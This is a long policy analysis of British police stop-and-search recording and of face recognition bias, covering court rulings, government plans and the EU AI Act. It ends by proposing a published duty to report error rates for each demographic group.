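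The government extended the duty to all forces anyway. *Post-Lawrence policing in England and Wales* argues that officers responding to Macpherson saw the new form as part of an attack on the police, and that their resistance kept it from serving its purpose. When the national duty ended in March 2011, most forces appeared to stop recording these encounters. Delsol, in *Riots in England*, reports that the West Midlands force dropped the practice entirely, while the Metropolitan Police kept it. Dropping the paper form saved officers three to five minutes each time, but forces that had found the records useful would have had a reason to keep them, and few did. Pearson and Rowe (2020), in *We spent seven years observing police stop and search in England*, found that stops without a search and vehicle checks receive much less scrutiny than searches do.

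### What inspectors found in the search records

The largest early check on the forms was *Stop and Search Powers* (2013), by the police inspectorate, then known as HMIC. Inspectors read 8,783 search records, at least 200 from each of the 43 forces. They found that 27% did not contain reasonable grounds, though supervisors had endorsed many of these. Most officers had received no training in the powers since joining. Only seven forces recorded how often officers found what they were looking for, and fewer than half had arranged for the public to scrutinise searches, which the code of practice required.

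Interviews suggest that the main problem was a lack of good grounds, although some of these officers may have had them and described them badly. OUPblog describes research in which officers talked freely about 128 searches they had made. In about a third of cases, even the officer's own account did not convince the researchers that the search was lawful.

The forms then improved quickly. In 2015 inspectors read another 4,259 records and found that 15% lacked reasonable grounds, according to HuffPost UK's *Police Watchdog Takes Chief Constables To Task Over Stop And Search Records*. HMIC's *Most police forces judged to be fair and ethical* reported that the share was almost two-thirds in one force. By 2017 the national figure had fallen to 6%, according to Police Professional's *Forces ‘could and should’ improve use of stop search* (2017).

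PACE had required officers to write down their grounds since 1986, so the requirement alone cannot explain an improvement that came after 2013. The change was that inspectors read the forms, published a failure rate and came back to check. Some of the improvement may be in how officers write, since they can learn to avoid vague phrases once they know that inspectors reject vague grounds.

In a later review, inspectors used a finer scale to grade more than 9,000 records from 2019. The Independent reported that they judged the grounds strong in a fifth, moderate in 42% and weak in another fifth. Weak grounds were more common in drug searches and in searches that officers started on their own initiative. A 94% pass rate can therefore include many searches that only just pass.

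### The Best Use scheme and the fall in searches

In 2014 the Home Office and the College of Policing launched the Best Use of Stop and Search scheme, which all 43 forces joined. They agreed to publish fuller data on the results of searches, let members of the public go on patrol with officers, and explain themselves to local people after large numbers of complaints. They also agreed to limit section 60 searches and to monitor the effect of stop and search on young people and ethnic minorities.

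| Year to March | Searches | Searches leading to arrest | Black to White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 1.2 million | 9% | 6 |
| 2015 | 539,788 | 14% | 4 to 5 |
| 2017 | about 300,000 | 17% | more than 8 |
| 2020 | 558,973 | 13% | 8.9 |

The number of searches fell by more than half between 2012 and 2015, while arrests from them fell by only about 30%, from roughly 108,000 to 76,000. Officers made about 660,000 fewer searches and some 32,000 fewer arrests, or one fewer arrest for every 20 searches dropped, which suggests they mostly gave up searches with weak grounds. The fall probably had little effect on crime. *Does Stop and Search Deter Crime?* (Tiratelli, Quinton and Bradford, 2018) compared searches with later crime in London boroughs over ten years and found that any deterrent effect was likely to be marginal.

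The scheme is harder to credit with the fall, because searches had been declining since 2009. Section 60 searches dropped from about 150,000 in the year to March 2009 to fewer than 5,000 four years later, before the scheme existed. Lennon and Murray attribute much of that drop to a court challenge and the campaign around it. In April 2014 Theresa May, then Home Secretary, also threatened to legislate if the number of searches did not come down.

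Forces were also slow to comply with the scheme, which they had joined voluntarily. StopWatch's *Stop and search statistics (2014/2015)* (2015) shows that searches fell by 40% in the year the scheme began. HMIC's *Best Use of Stop and Search* reports that only 11 of the 43 forces were meeting every part of the scheme when inspected in 2015. Another 19 failed on one or two parts, and 13 failed on three or more. The largest fall in searches therefore came while three-quarters of forces were not fully complying.

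The Home Secretary suspended the 13 worst forces from the scheme in February 2016 and put the other 19 on notice, according to HMIC's *Most forces have achieved compliance with the Stop and Search scheme*. When inspectors returned to the 13 that summer, only six were fully compliant. StopWatch (2016) complained that the inspectorate then declared the rest compliant without formally inspecting them again. Public embarrassment seems to have made forces comply with the scheme's procedures, but it took two years and repeated visits.

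The table also shows how easily the gains reversed. Between 2017 and 2020, police came under pressure over knife crime and the government relaxed the scheme's limits on section 60, a change explained in the UK Government's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2019). Searches nearly doubled and the share leading to arrest fell from 17% to 13%. Officers had to record their searches throughout, so searches can rise or fall steeply under the same duty.

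None of this narrowed the disparity. HMICFRS's *Disproportionate use of police powers* found that the gap between Black and White search rates had grown while the number of searches fell. Part of that growth comes from outdated population figures, which inflated the later ratios. The corrected 2020 ratio is about 7, which still shows no improvement since 2012.

Black people can benefit from a fall in searches even when the ratio of Black to White search rates grows. Suppose police cut searches from 60 to 24 per 1,000 Black people and from 10 to 3 per 1,000 White people. The ratio rises from 6 to 8, but police make 36 fewer searches for every 1,000 Black people. A government might reasonably call this a success if it wanted to reduce the number of innocent Black people searched, but not if it wanted equal treatment.

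Publication was also supposed to address the disparity. HMICFRS's *Forces working hard to improve their legitimacy* (2017) told forces to analyse their disparities and, from July 2018, to publish the analysis and any action taken every year. In the year to March 2020, the ethnicity of the person searched was "not stated" in 17% of records, up from 10% three years earlier, and in one force the figure was 34%. HMICFRS said that recording ethnicity is a legal requirement and that failure to comply should have consequences, which suggests that it usually had none.

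### Stop data in Scotland and the United States

Scotland shows what can happen without rules like those in PACE. Its police had almost the same statutory powers as police in England and Wales, but they could still search people by consent and had no detailed code. In the year to March 2006, police in the two jurisdictions recorded similar search rates. Seven years later, Scottish police recorded 129 searches per 1,000 people, compared with 18 in England and Wales. About 70% of the Scottish searches were by consent. Without them, the Scottish rate would have been about 39 per 1,000, so consent searches account for roughly four-fifths of the gap.

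Lennon and Murray conclude that legal rules restrain police, even though officers often get around them. The comparison supports this conclusion, with some reservations. Strathclyde's chief constable set numerical targets for searches, which would have raised the total under most rules. The Scottish figures were also poor, and Scottish Legal News' *HMICS report proposes statutory code for stop and search* reports that inspectors had no confidence in them in 2015. Finally, the English ban on searching without a legal power mattered most, because a form alone would not have stopped a search that needed no grounds.

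Scotland ended consent searches in May 2017 and introduced a statutory code of practice. The Scottish Government's *Stop and Search code of practice* compares the twelve months before and after the change. The share of searches that found something rose from 31% to 38%. The published figures imply that searches fell by about a quarter while successful ones fell by only 8%, excluding searches under warrant, which police had only recently begun to record. Find rates rose for drugs, stolen property and weapons, and the improvement remained after the researchers allowed for the time, place and type of search. Police also became less likely to single out teenagers.

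This is the best evidence in Britain that a package of rules can improve the quality of searches. But the evaluation had no comparison group, and searches had been falling since the inspectors' critical 2015 report. The Scottish Government's *Code of practice for stop and search in Scotland*, an interim review, did not attribute the drop in searches directly to the code. The evaluation also cannot separate the effect of better records from that of ending consent searches. The right to a copy of the record cannot have contributed much, because only 11 people asked for one in the first year.

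California's Racial and Identity Profiling Act of 2015 goes further than PACE. It requires officers to record every stop, whether or not they search anyone, and to enter the race, sex and age they perceive instead of asking. This avoids the blank answers that weaken the English figures. The largest agencies began recording in July 2018 and the rest followed by 2022. The law has produced far better evidence of disparities than California had before, but nobody can measure whether it reduced them, because most agencies have no comparable figures from before the duty began.

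Officers can also record a driver's race incorrectly, as happened in Texas. State troopers there had to record the race of drivers they stopped, and in 2015 the television station KXAN found that they had entered large numbers of Hispanic drivers as White. These errors made any disparity affecting Hispanic drivers look smaller than it was. The state police then told troopers to ask drivers their race. Journalists could expose the problem because the records also contained surnames, which an anonymous table would have left out.

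### Companies named for biased face analysis

The best-known evidence that publicity changes AI products is a 2019 study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, *Actionable Auditing*. A year earlier, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had published error rates for three companies' programs that guess whether a face is male or female. All three did worst on women with darker skin. Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' updated programs in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named. These are the error rates for women with darker skin:

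| Company | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The study does not quite show that the named companies improved more than the others, although people often cite it as proof, because Amazon and Kairos had no earlier score. They may have been improving as well, from an even worse start. Publicity is still the most likely explanation for the named companies' improvement, since all three released much better products within about a year of learning their results, while Amazon and Kairos were as bad as some of the three had been.

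Later events limit what the result can support. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed a person's sex. Samuel Dooley and colleagues tested products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a different task, detecting faces in blurred or damaged images, and found more errors for older people and people with darker skin. Fixing the publicly measured fault had not guaranteed equal performance on other tasks.

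The companies also had customers who could go elsewhere. Police forces do not compete for the people they scan, so a force with a bad error rate loses no business. Pressure on it has to come from a regulator, a court or an elected body. Publicity could still put pressure on the companies that supply police, if forces are willing to change supplier.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary comparing selection rates by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two, and must tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no maximum disparity, so an employer may publish a wide one and keep using the tool.

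The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, used no such software, or had decided that a manager's involvement exempted them.

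Employers with bad audit results also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, so the published audits probably show better results than the unpublished ones. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city had found one breach among 32 companies, whereas state auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

Police forces could use the same exemption. Human operators check their face matches, so a duty limited to software that "replaces" an officer's judgement would cover almost nothing. A law could avoid this by naming the uses it covers, such as every search of custody photographs.

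### Face recognition reports in Detroit and New Orleans

Detroit's civilian police board adopted a policy in 2019 that limited face recognition to still images and serious crimes, and required weekly reports on its use. The police ran about 70 searches in 2020 up to late June, nearly all of them for Black people. Black people are about 78% of the city's residents, so the makeup of the population does not fully explain this result. A fairer comparison would be with the people suspected of those crimes, but the weekly reports did not provide one.

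The reports gave critics figures to use in their arguments, but they did not stop wrongful arrests. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff after more than three years of weekly reports. The ban on arresting people because of a match alone came from Robert Williams's lawsuit. Unlike readers of the weekly reports, the lawyers and judge in that case could examine how one investigation had gone wrong and bind the police to a remedy.

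In 2022, New Orleans allowed its police to use face recognition for violent crimes and required them to report to the city council. Politico obtained the records for October 2022 to August 2023. Police had completed 15 searches, 14 for Black suspects. Nine searches found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Only one search led to an arrest. The error rate is very uncertain with numbers this small, but council members had enough information to question whether the technology was worth having.

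However, the police's reports to the council left out most of their use of face recognition. The reports described a tool that police rarely used and that rarely worked, but not the live alerts that officers relied on. The Washington Post revealed in May 2025 that a private network of more than 200 cameras had been sending these alerts to officers' phones since early 2023, contributing to at least 34 arrests. The police chief had paused the alerts that April.

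### Two readings of the evidence

Supporters of recording argue that it made disparities visible and gave people something to contest. Delsol argues that PACE records supplied the evidence of ethnic profiling and helped to develop ways of reducing it. Inspectors could find that 27% of searches lacked recorded grounds only because the law required officers to write the grounds down. In New Orleans, the city council could discuss three wrong matches out of six, whereas Parliament cannot discuss an equivalent figure for the police national database.

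The opposing view is that records made stop and search look respectable without changing it. Supervisors signed forms that contained no lawful grounds, and the ratio of Black to White search rates was no lower in 2020 than in 2012. Weekly reports would not by themselves stop Detroit's police from arresting the wrong person.

The evidence supports the first view as it applies to people outside the police, and much of the second as it applies to officers. Recording by itself did little to restrain officers. Their conduct, or at least their paperwork, improved when somebody with power over the force read the records and followed up. *The Recording of Police Stops* (Shiner, Delsol and Neild, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from interviews with 35 people in several countries, over half of them serving police officers. It argues that a record's value depends on what a police department does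 with it, and recommends publishing the full anonymised data so that outsiders can do their own analysis.

Compliance also depends on who makes the record. In the Home Office pilot, officers decided after each encounter whether to fill in a form, and they left most encounters unrecorded. Some American forces avoid this by having officers report each stop by radio to a control room, which creates the record. Shiner and colleagues find that this encourages compliance. Face recognition software can log its own searches, but that advantage disappears if the law covers only some of the systems in use, as in New Orleans, or lets the users decide, as in New York.

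Records also need to include the result. English forces could not judge their searches properly when only seven forces recorded what officers found. The equivalent for police AI would be recording whether a match was correct.

The hardest condition to meet is that a bad result must have consequences. When British police chiefs reversed the threshold change in 2024, they already knew about the bias, but they had no duty to publish the figures and nobody outside the police had to approve the decision. The history of stop and search gives little reason to expect that publication would have removed the disparity. Search figures by ethnicity have been public since the 1990s, and no evaluation has shown that publishing them narrowed the gap. The case for a reporting duty is stronger for face recognition, because a force can replace biased software with a better product.

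## What the law requires and what a subgroup reporting duty would add

Police in Britain already have a legal duty to find out whether their software treats some groups worse than others. This follows from the Public Sector Equality Duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The section does not mention software, error rates or test results. A court case about two police deployments in Cardiff established most of what the duty requires for face recognition.

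### The Bridges ruling

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's live facial recognition cameras on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. The force had used the cameras about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020). A lower court dismissed his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds in August 2020. The judges found that the rules gave officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, that the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had breached the equality duty. They rejected his argument that the cameras interfered disproportionately with his privacy, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor.

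Bridges never alleged that the software was biased, and there was no clear evidence that it was. The lower court counted this against him, but the Court of Appeal said in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) that this reasoning put the cart before the horse. The public sector equality duty exists so that a public body does not overlook information it ought to consider. A force that lacks the information must take reasonable steps to get it. The duty lasts as long as the force uses the software, and the force cannot delegate it.

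South Wales Police argued that an officer checked every alert before anyone approached a member of the public. The judges did not accept this as an answer. People also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and the force had not learned from checking individual alerts whether its software was biased.

The force also relied on a constable, Dominic Edgell, who reviewed 290 alerts and found 208 were false. He recorded 98% of the people correctly matched and 98.5% of those wrongly matched as "white north European", and reported seeing no bias. The judges replied that he did not know the ethnicity or sex of the people who had walked past without setting off an alert, because the system had deleted their data. They accepted that the force could not recover this information, but said the software still needed testing.

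Edgell's figures for women and men show how easily a force can misread its own log. The log supports neither a finding of bias against women nor Edgell's conclusion that there was none. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men, a gap too large to put down to chance if the alerts were independent. But many of the women's false alerts involved the same two people, whose features were so generic that the software kept confusing others with them. A watchlist with few women on it would also raise the share of women's alerts that were false, even if the software were equally accurate for both sexes.

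The supplier, NEC, said that its training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The judges thought this secrecy might be understandable, but said it did not relieve the force of its own duty. They also rejected the argument that a trial needs less scrutiny, since a trial is when a force should be collecting this information. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) see the ruling as part of a trend, along with decisions in Canada and the Netherlands, in which courts make governments test their algorithms instead of leaving the public to prove discrimination.

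*Bridges* strongly supports compulsory testing but gives much weaker support to compulsory publication. The equality duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision, so once a force has rigorously considered the effect on different groups, it can decide how much weight to give that effect. A force could therefore test its software, find a disparity, consider it carefully and keep using the software. Separate regulations from 2017 require English forces to publish equality information every year, including information about people affected by their policies, but they do not require error rates.

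Enforcement is also slow. The ruling came 32 months after the cameras first scanned Bridges, and he won only a declaration that the force had broken the law. A claimant also needs evidence. When Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged the Metropolitan Police in 2026, the High Court remarked that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. This was not a ruling on the equality duty, and it is hard to make a strong claim of disparity when the police delete the data needed to calculate it.

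### The government's plan

Current rules on testing depend partly on who pays. Policing minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in April 2026 that software supplied or funded by the Home Office must have an independent bias test. Forces that buy their own must make sure it does not show "unacceptable levels of bias". In its guidance on live cameras, the College of Policing expects the software to be independently tested before use. In her answer, Jones mentioned no equivalent guidance for retrospective searches, where the laboratory found the worst disparities.

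The plan the Home Office announced on 4 November 2026 would extend independent testing to any technology that police use. The new watchdog would advise on standards, examine how forces use the technology and make recommendations to ministers. Court injunctions would be reserved for extreme cases. The government would write a statutory code of practice in consultation with the watchdog, and a separate code for shops and other businesses.

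According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, and the law would give users of the technology specific powers and obligations. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) adds that the government wants systems to be based on sound science and kept under review. Continuing review goes further than a single test before purchase, but it might not include new field trials.

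The government intends to put all this into a Police Reform Bill. It had not laid the Bill before Parliament by 17 November, when William Webster, the independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded to the plan. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the promise of compliance powers but asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, and whether the new body would have enough money.

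The Home Office's announcement includes no requirement to publish the results of bias tests or the errors forces make when using the technology. In May an MP asked whether every force would have to publish consistent data on live face recognition. Sarah Jones replied that the Bill would "give due consideration to reporting and transparency", which allows for a reporting duty but does not promise one. Parliament has a chance to ask for more through the Home Affairs Committee's inquiry, which opened on 25 November and will examine police technology. The committee has noted concerns about bias in face recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026).

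### The plan beside PACE

PACE combined a general search power with a code and a written record of each search. The new plan has the first two, but the announcement includes no equivalent of the search record. The plan also has an outside regulator with a route to court, which Part I of PACE lacked. The government is planning the code from the start, whereas ministers agreed to a stop-and-search code only in the last weeks before PACE became law.

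The test for using the new power is also looser than the one in section 1 of PACE. Police would use live cameras only when officers believed that wanted people could be in the area. As under section 60, the belief is about a place, and it will nearly always be true on a busy street in a large city. The system compares every passer-by's face with the watchlist before an officer suspects anybody.

Oswald and colleagues describe a similar reversal in software that scans crowds for hidden weapons, which turns stop and search into "search and stop". PACE's safeguards begin when an officer decides to search a person. An exact copy of the PACE record would start when an officer approached someone and would leave out everyone the software had already scanned.

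PACE's history also bears on Webster's question about the Act and the code. Administrative rules first added ethnicity to the search record. The statute included it only in 2011, through an amendment that also removed the requirement to record the result of the search. *Response to the UK Government's consultation on new legal framework* (Gikay, 2026) recommends putting the general rules and main safeguards in an Act and the detailed rules in secondary legislation. On that model, the Act should contain the duty to publish errors for each group, including combinations of sex and ethnicity, and the code could define the ethnic categories and the format. If the whole duty were in the code, a later minister could weaken it much more easily.

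### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which does not bind British police, covers how software performs for different groups, though mainly for the benefit of buyers and regulators. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or a suspect in a listed serious crime. National law must also allow the technology for these purposes, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use.

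Other duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include police face recognition:

- Under Article 10, developers must examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.
- Under Article 13, the instructions must state how accurate the system is and, "when appropriate", how it performs for particular groups.
- Under Article 26, police who run retrospective searches must report on their use every year to the national regulators for AI products and data protection.

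These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment, which took effect on the 27th, had postponed them. They will now apply to uses such as police face recognition from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The EU AI Act would not give the public error rates for each subgroup. A developer can argue that figures for particular groups are not "appropriate". The annual reports go to regulators, need not break errors down by ethnicity and can omit sensitive operational details. The EU's database lists police systems in a section closed to the public. Still, a company such as Idemia that sells to police in both Britain and the EU may have to prepare subgroup figures for its European customers, and a British force could then ask for the same document at little extra cost.

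### Testing, continuing audit or strict limits

The Home Office's case for relying on tests is stronger than its critics usually allow. A laboratory can run thousands of searches for which it knows the right answer, with equal numbers of people from each group. A deployment log contains few errors, and it doesn't show who was in the crowd or which suspects the software missed. Sarah Jones says testing helps to find the setting at which police can use software "safely and fairly". An officer then checks each match, and in the Home Office's announcement Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, stresses that a real officer makes the final decision. Publishing a small number of errors from deployments could also mislead people, because they could interpret the same ten false alerts as a scandal or a success.

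This argument depends on forces staying at the tested setting, and in 2024 police chiefs restored a threshold that they knew produced biased results. A test report cannot show which threshold a force later used. The judges in *Bridges* did not consider the human check sufficient, and field research gives another reason to doubt it. Oswald and colleagues cite Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray's observation that when operators disagreed about a live match, they mostly confirmed the computer's decision.

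The Home Office also says its new retrospective software, which forces can start using in 2027, is proven to be "without bias". A test on about 400 volunteers can't prove that, however well the software performed.

Webster's alternative is continuous supervision. *Home Office Consultation*, his response to the government's consultation, calls for independent evaluation before and during use, including tests under real operating conditions. He wants thresholds, false positives and false negatives to be monitored and audited. Forces could audit themselves at first, with the regulator checking samples and penalising forces that did not cooperate. He also wants evaluations to be clear and accessible to the public before a system goes into use.

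Oswald and colleagues propose a stricter system with three levels of risk. Live face recognition would be high-risk, so the regulator would have to certify the software and approve its use in advance. Retrospective searching would be medium-risk, and the force would notify the regulator, follow its code and register the results of a scientific evaluation. They explicitly model the new codes on PACE's, and want them to cover threshold changes and "which error rates are monitored and why".

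Their argument for continuing scrutiny is convincing because performance varies with the light, the camera and the person at the screen. Their division between medium and high risk is less convincing, because retrospective searches produced the largest known disparity in British police software, and the person whose photograph comes up is not there to object. A regulator that certified only live systems would not have had to certify the Cognitec software unless police wanted to use a match as evidence, which the proposal counts as high-risk.

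Campaigners start with whether and when these technologies should be used. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argues that the law should prohibit face recognition in most cases and otherwise allow it only in very specific circumstances. Big Brother Watch (2026) stresses how intrusive the technology is and how fast it has spread without specific legislation. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, wants rules based on what a tool is for, covering every public body that enforces the law. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also addresses which purposes should justify the technology and who should authorise it, neither of which can be decided from an error rate.

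The case for putting limits first is that accuracy protects only the people the software would otherwise misidentify. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3,300 faces for every arrest, and perfect software would have scanned just as many faces. The Home Office says police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven of them. People can reasonably think the other 79 stops were worthwhile, but they need to know about those stops to judge.

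The Court of Appeal considered the cameras proportionate in *Bridges*, which counts against a complete ban, although it was weighing the effect of two deployments on one man. Ministers accept that there should be some limit. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* quotes Sarah Jones saying she would not expect police to use the cameras over an unpaid parking fine. The dispute is therefore about where to set the limit, and Parliament would have to settle it even if every system were equally accurate for everyone.

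Campaigners have another reason to be wary of a reporting duty. A table of tiny error rates could make mass scanning look acceptable, much as completed search forms once made weak searches look respectable. But a lack of figures can have the same effect. For years South Wales Police could say that nobody had shown its software to be biased, because nobody had tested it. The best protection is to publish the errors alongside the number of people scanned and the number stopped after a correct alert and then released.

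### A workable report

No single error rate covers every use of face recognition, so the report needs several parts. The design below combines laboratory tests, which have known denominators, with records of what happened to people afterwards.

| Part | What to publish for each group | Denominator | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software test | False and true positive identification rates at the threshold in use | People tested and searches run | Before first use and after each change of version or threshold |
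| Live cameras | False alerts, stops after them, and stops after correct alerts that led to no action | People scanned, with the crowd's make-up estimated from a sample | Every three months |
| Retrospective searches | Matches that operators accepted, and those later found to be wrong | Searches run | Every three months |
| Phone searches | Reasons for scans, matches, and matches found to be wrong | People scanned | Every three months |
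| Arrests | Arrests of the wrong person, and hours in custody | Arrests in which a match played a part | Every year, with a revision a year later |

Each part would also include the software version and the threshold. For live cameras, it would include the size and make-up of the watchlist. For retrospective searches, it would include the make-up of the photograph database and the typical quality of the probe images. The Home Office has refused to say which threshold police use for the national database. This secrecy is hard to justify, because the Metropolitan Police publishes its threshold for live cameras and wanted people cannot change their faces to score below a known threshold.

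Retrospective searches need two breakdowns by ethnicity, one for the person in the probe image and one for the person in the custody photograph. The software's accuracy depends mainly on the person in the probe image, but a false match puts the person in the custody photograph at risk of arrest. The ethnicity of the person in the probe image will sometimes be an operator's guess, while the other person's should be on file. Arrests have to be reported in a yearly table because police may discover a mistake months later, and the table's revision would pick up cases that were still open.

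**Ethnicity data.** A force using live cameras can estimate how many people it scans from each ethnic group without keeping their faces. In *Bridges*, the force's counsel argued that deleting the faces of people who are not on a watchlist made the missing denominator impossible to obtain, but a force needs only the make-up of the crowd. Suppose the cameras scan 50,000 people, and observers on the street note the apparent ethnicity and sex of a random 1,000 of them, without keeping names or pictures. If 60 appear to be Black women, the force can estimate that it scanned about 3,000 Black women, with a 95% range of roughly 2,300 to 3,700.

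The officer who speaks to someone after a false alert should record the person's apparent ethnicity and also ask how they define it themselves. The two often differ, and the false alert rate for each group would be distorted if the people wrongly flagged were classified one way and the crowd the other.

A single deployment can produce too few errors to show whether a system is within the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000. Suppose two of the 3,000 Black women set off a false alert. The rate is 1 in 1,500, but the 95% range runs from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 400, with values on both sides of the limit. If 20 similar deployments produced 40 false alerts among 60,000 Black women, the rate would be the same but the range would narrow to between about 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 1,100, which is within the limit. These ranges treat the crowd estimate as exact and the errors as independent, so the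 real ones would be somewhat wider.

The regulator should therefore combine results from different forces, provided they use the same version of the software at the same threshold. It should publish the ranges as well as the rates. Oswald and colleagues suggest replacing tests of statistical significance with Bayesian methods, which estimate how likely disparities of different sizes are. That would discourage forces from describing a lack of evidence of disparity as proof of fairness.

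Combining characteristics leaves fewer cases in each group. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and five age bands give 50 combinations, and London's live cameras raised only ten false alerts in a year. The standard breakdown should combine ethnicity with sex, since that revealed the high error rate for Black women, and age should have a separate table. The laboratory test and the pooled national data could support finer breakdowns. If a rural force's table could make one person recognisable, the regulator can include that case in the national total and keep the local figure on file.

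Officers interviewed by Oswald and colleagues suggested that a rigorous evaluation could take up to 30% of a project's budget. The researchers fear that forces will rely on the supplier's assurances instead. They also found forces tackling identical problems separately and buying incompatible tools. Testing each product once nationally would spread the cost, and the government's plan to buy police technology centrally would make that easier. Software can produce most of the search counts automatically. Tracing what happened after a match would be the expensive part of the routine work, but it is also the part that can reveal a wrongful arrest.

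Forces could still make their figures look better. Officers might leave ethnicity blank, as they often do on search forms. If a force had 20 wrong matches, eight for Black people and four with no ethnicity recorded, the true share for Black people could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Publishing that full range would show how much the blanks matter. A force might also run searches on a tool that the law does not cover, so the duty should cover the activity, such as comparing a face with stored photographs, whatever the tool is called. The regulator would need to compare a sample of case files with the software's logs to find matches that police had wrongly recorded as correct.

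### What a bad result should trigger

A rule that stopped police from using software only when a test found a statistically significant disparity would encourage small tests, which are less likely to detect one. Parliament could instead have the code set a maximum false positive identification rate and require a test to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate for each group is below it. With a limit of 0.5%, the laboratory would have to search for about 600 different people in each group without a false positive. Testing Asian, Black and White women and men as separate groups would therefore take about 3,600 volunteers, roughly nine times as many as the National Physical Laboratory recruited. A national testing programme could afford this, though a single force hardly could.

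Under that limit, one group's error rate could still be 100 times another's, but the gap could not exceed half a percentage point. The regulator should still ask for an explanation of a large ratio, because a rival product may not have the problem. It should also look at missed matches, since a force can meet almost any limit on false positives by raising the threshold until the software matches hardly anyone.

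Changes to the threshold need a separate rule. A force would have to publish the error rates for each group at both settings and get the regulator's approval before lowering it, except in emergencies such as a kidnapping. Under this rule, the police chiefs who reversed the 2024 increase would have had to persuade someone outside the police. They might have succeeded, since a higher threshold misses some true matches, but they would have had to show how many.

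A single wrongful arrest should trigger action. The force would tell the person that software had contributed to the arrest, and somebody outside the investigation would review the file within a fixed time, perhaps 28 days. If the combined figures showed a disparity in errors or stops, each force involved would have three months to publish an explanation and say what it would change. The disparity might have an innocent explanation, such as a watchlist drawn up after a particular crime, but the regulator would decide whether to accept it.

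The regulator also needs a milder power than an injunction, which the government reserves for extreme cases and a cautious official may never seek. Webster proposes that the regulator first issue compliance notices specifying what a force must fix, then order the force to stop using the technology if it could seriously harm the public, and finally seek an injunction. He also proposes that the regulator report breaches to Parliament.

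These powers are useful only if someone is in post to use them. Webster's office already decides in some PACE cases whether police may keep a person's biometric data. When his post was vacant for a long time, a considerable backlog built up because the law allowed only the commissioner to consider these cases. He wants the new law to let deputies act, so that a vacancy cannot stop the work again.
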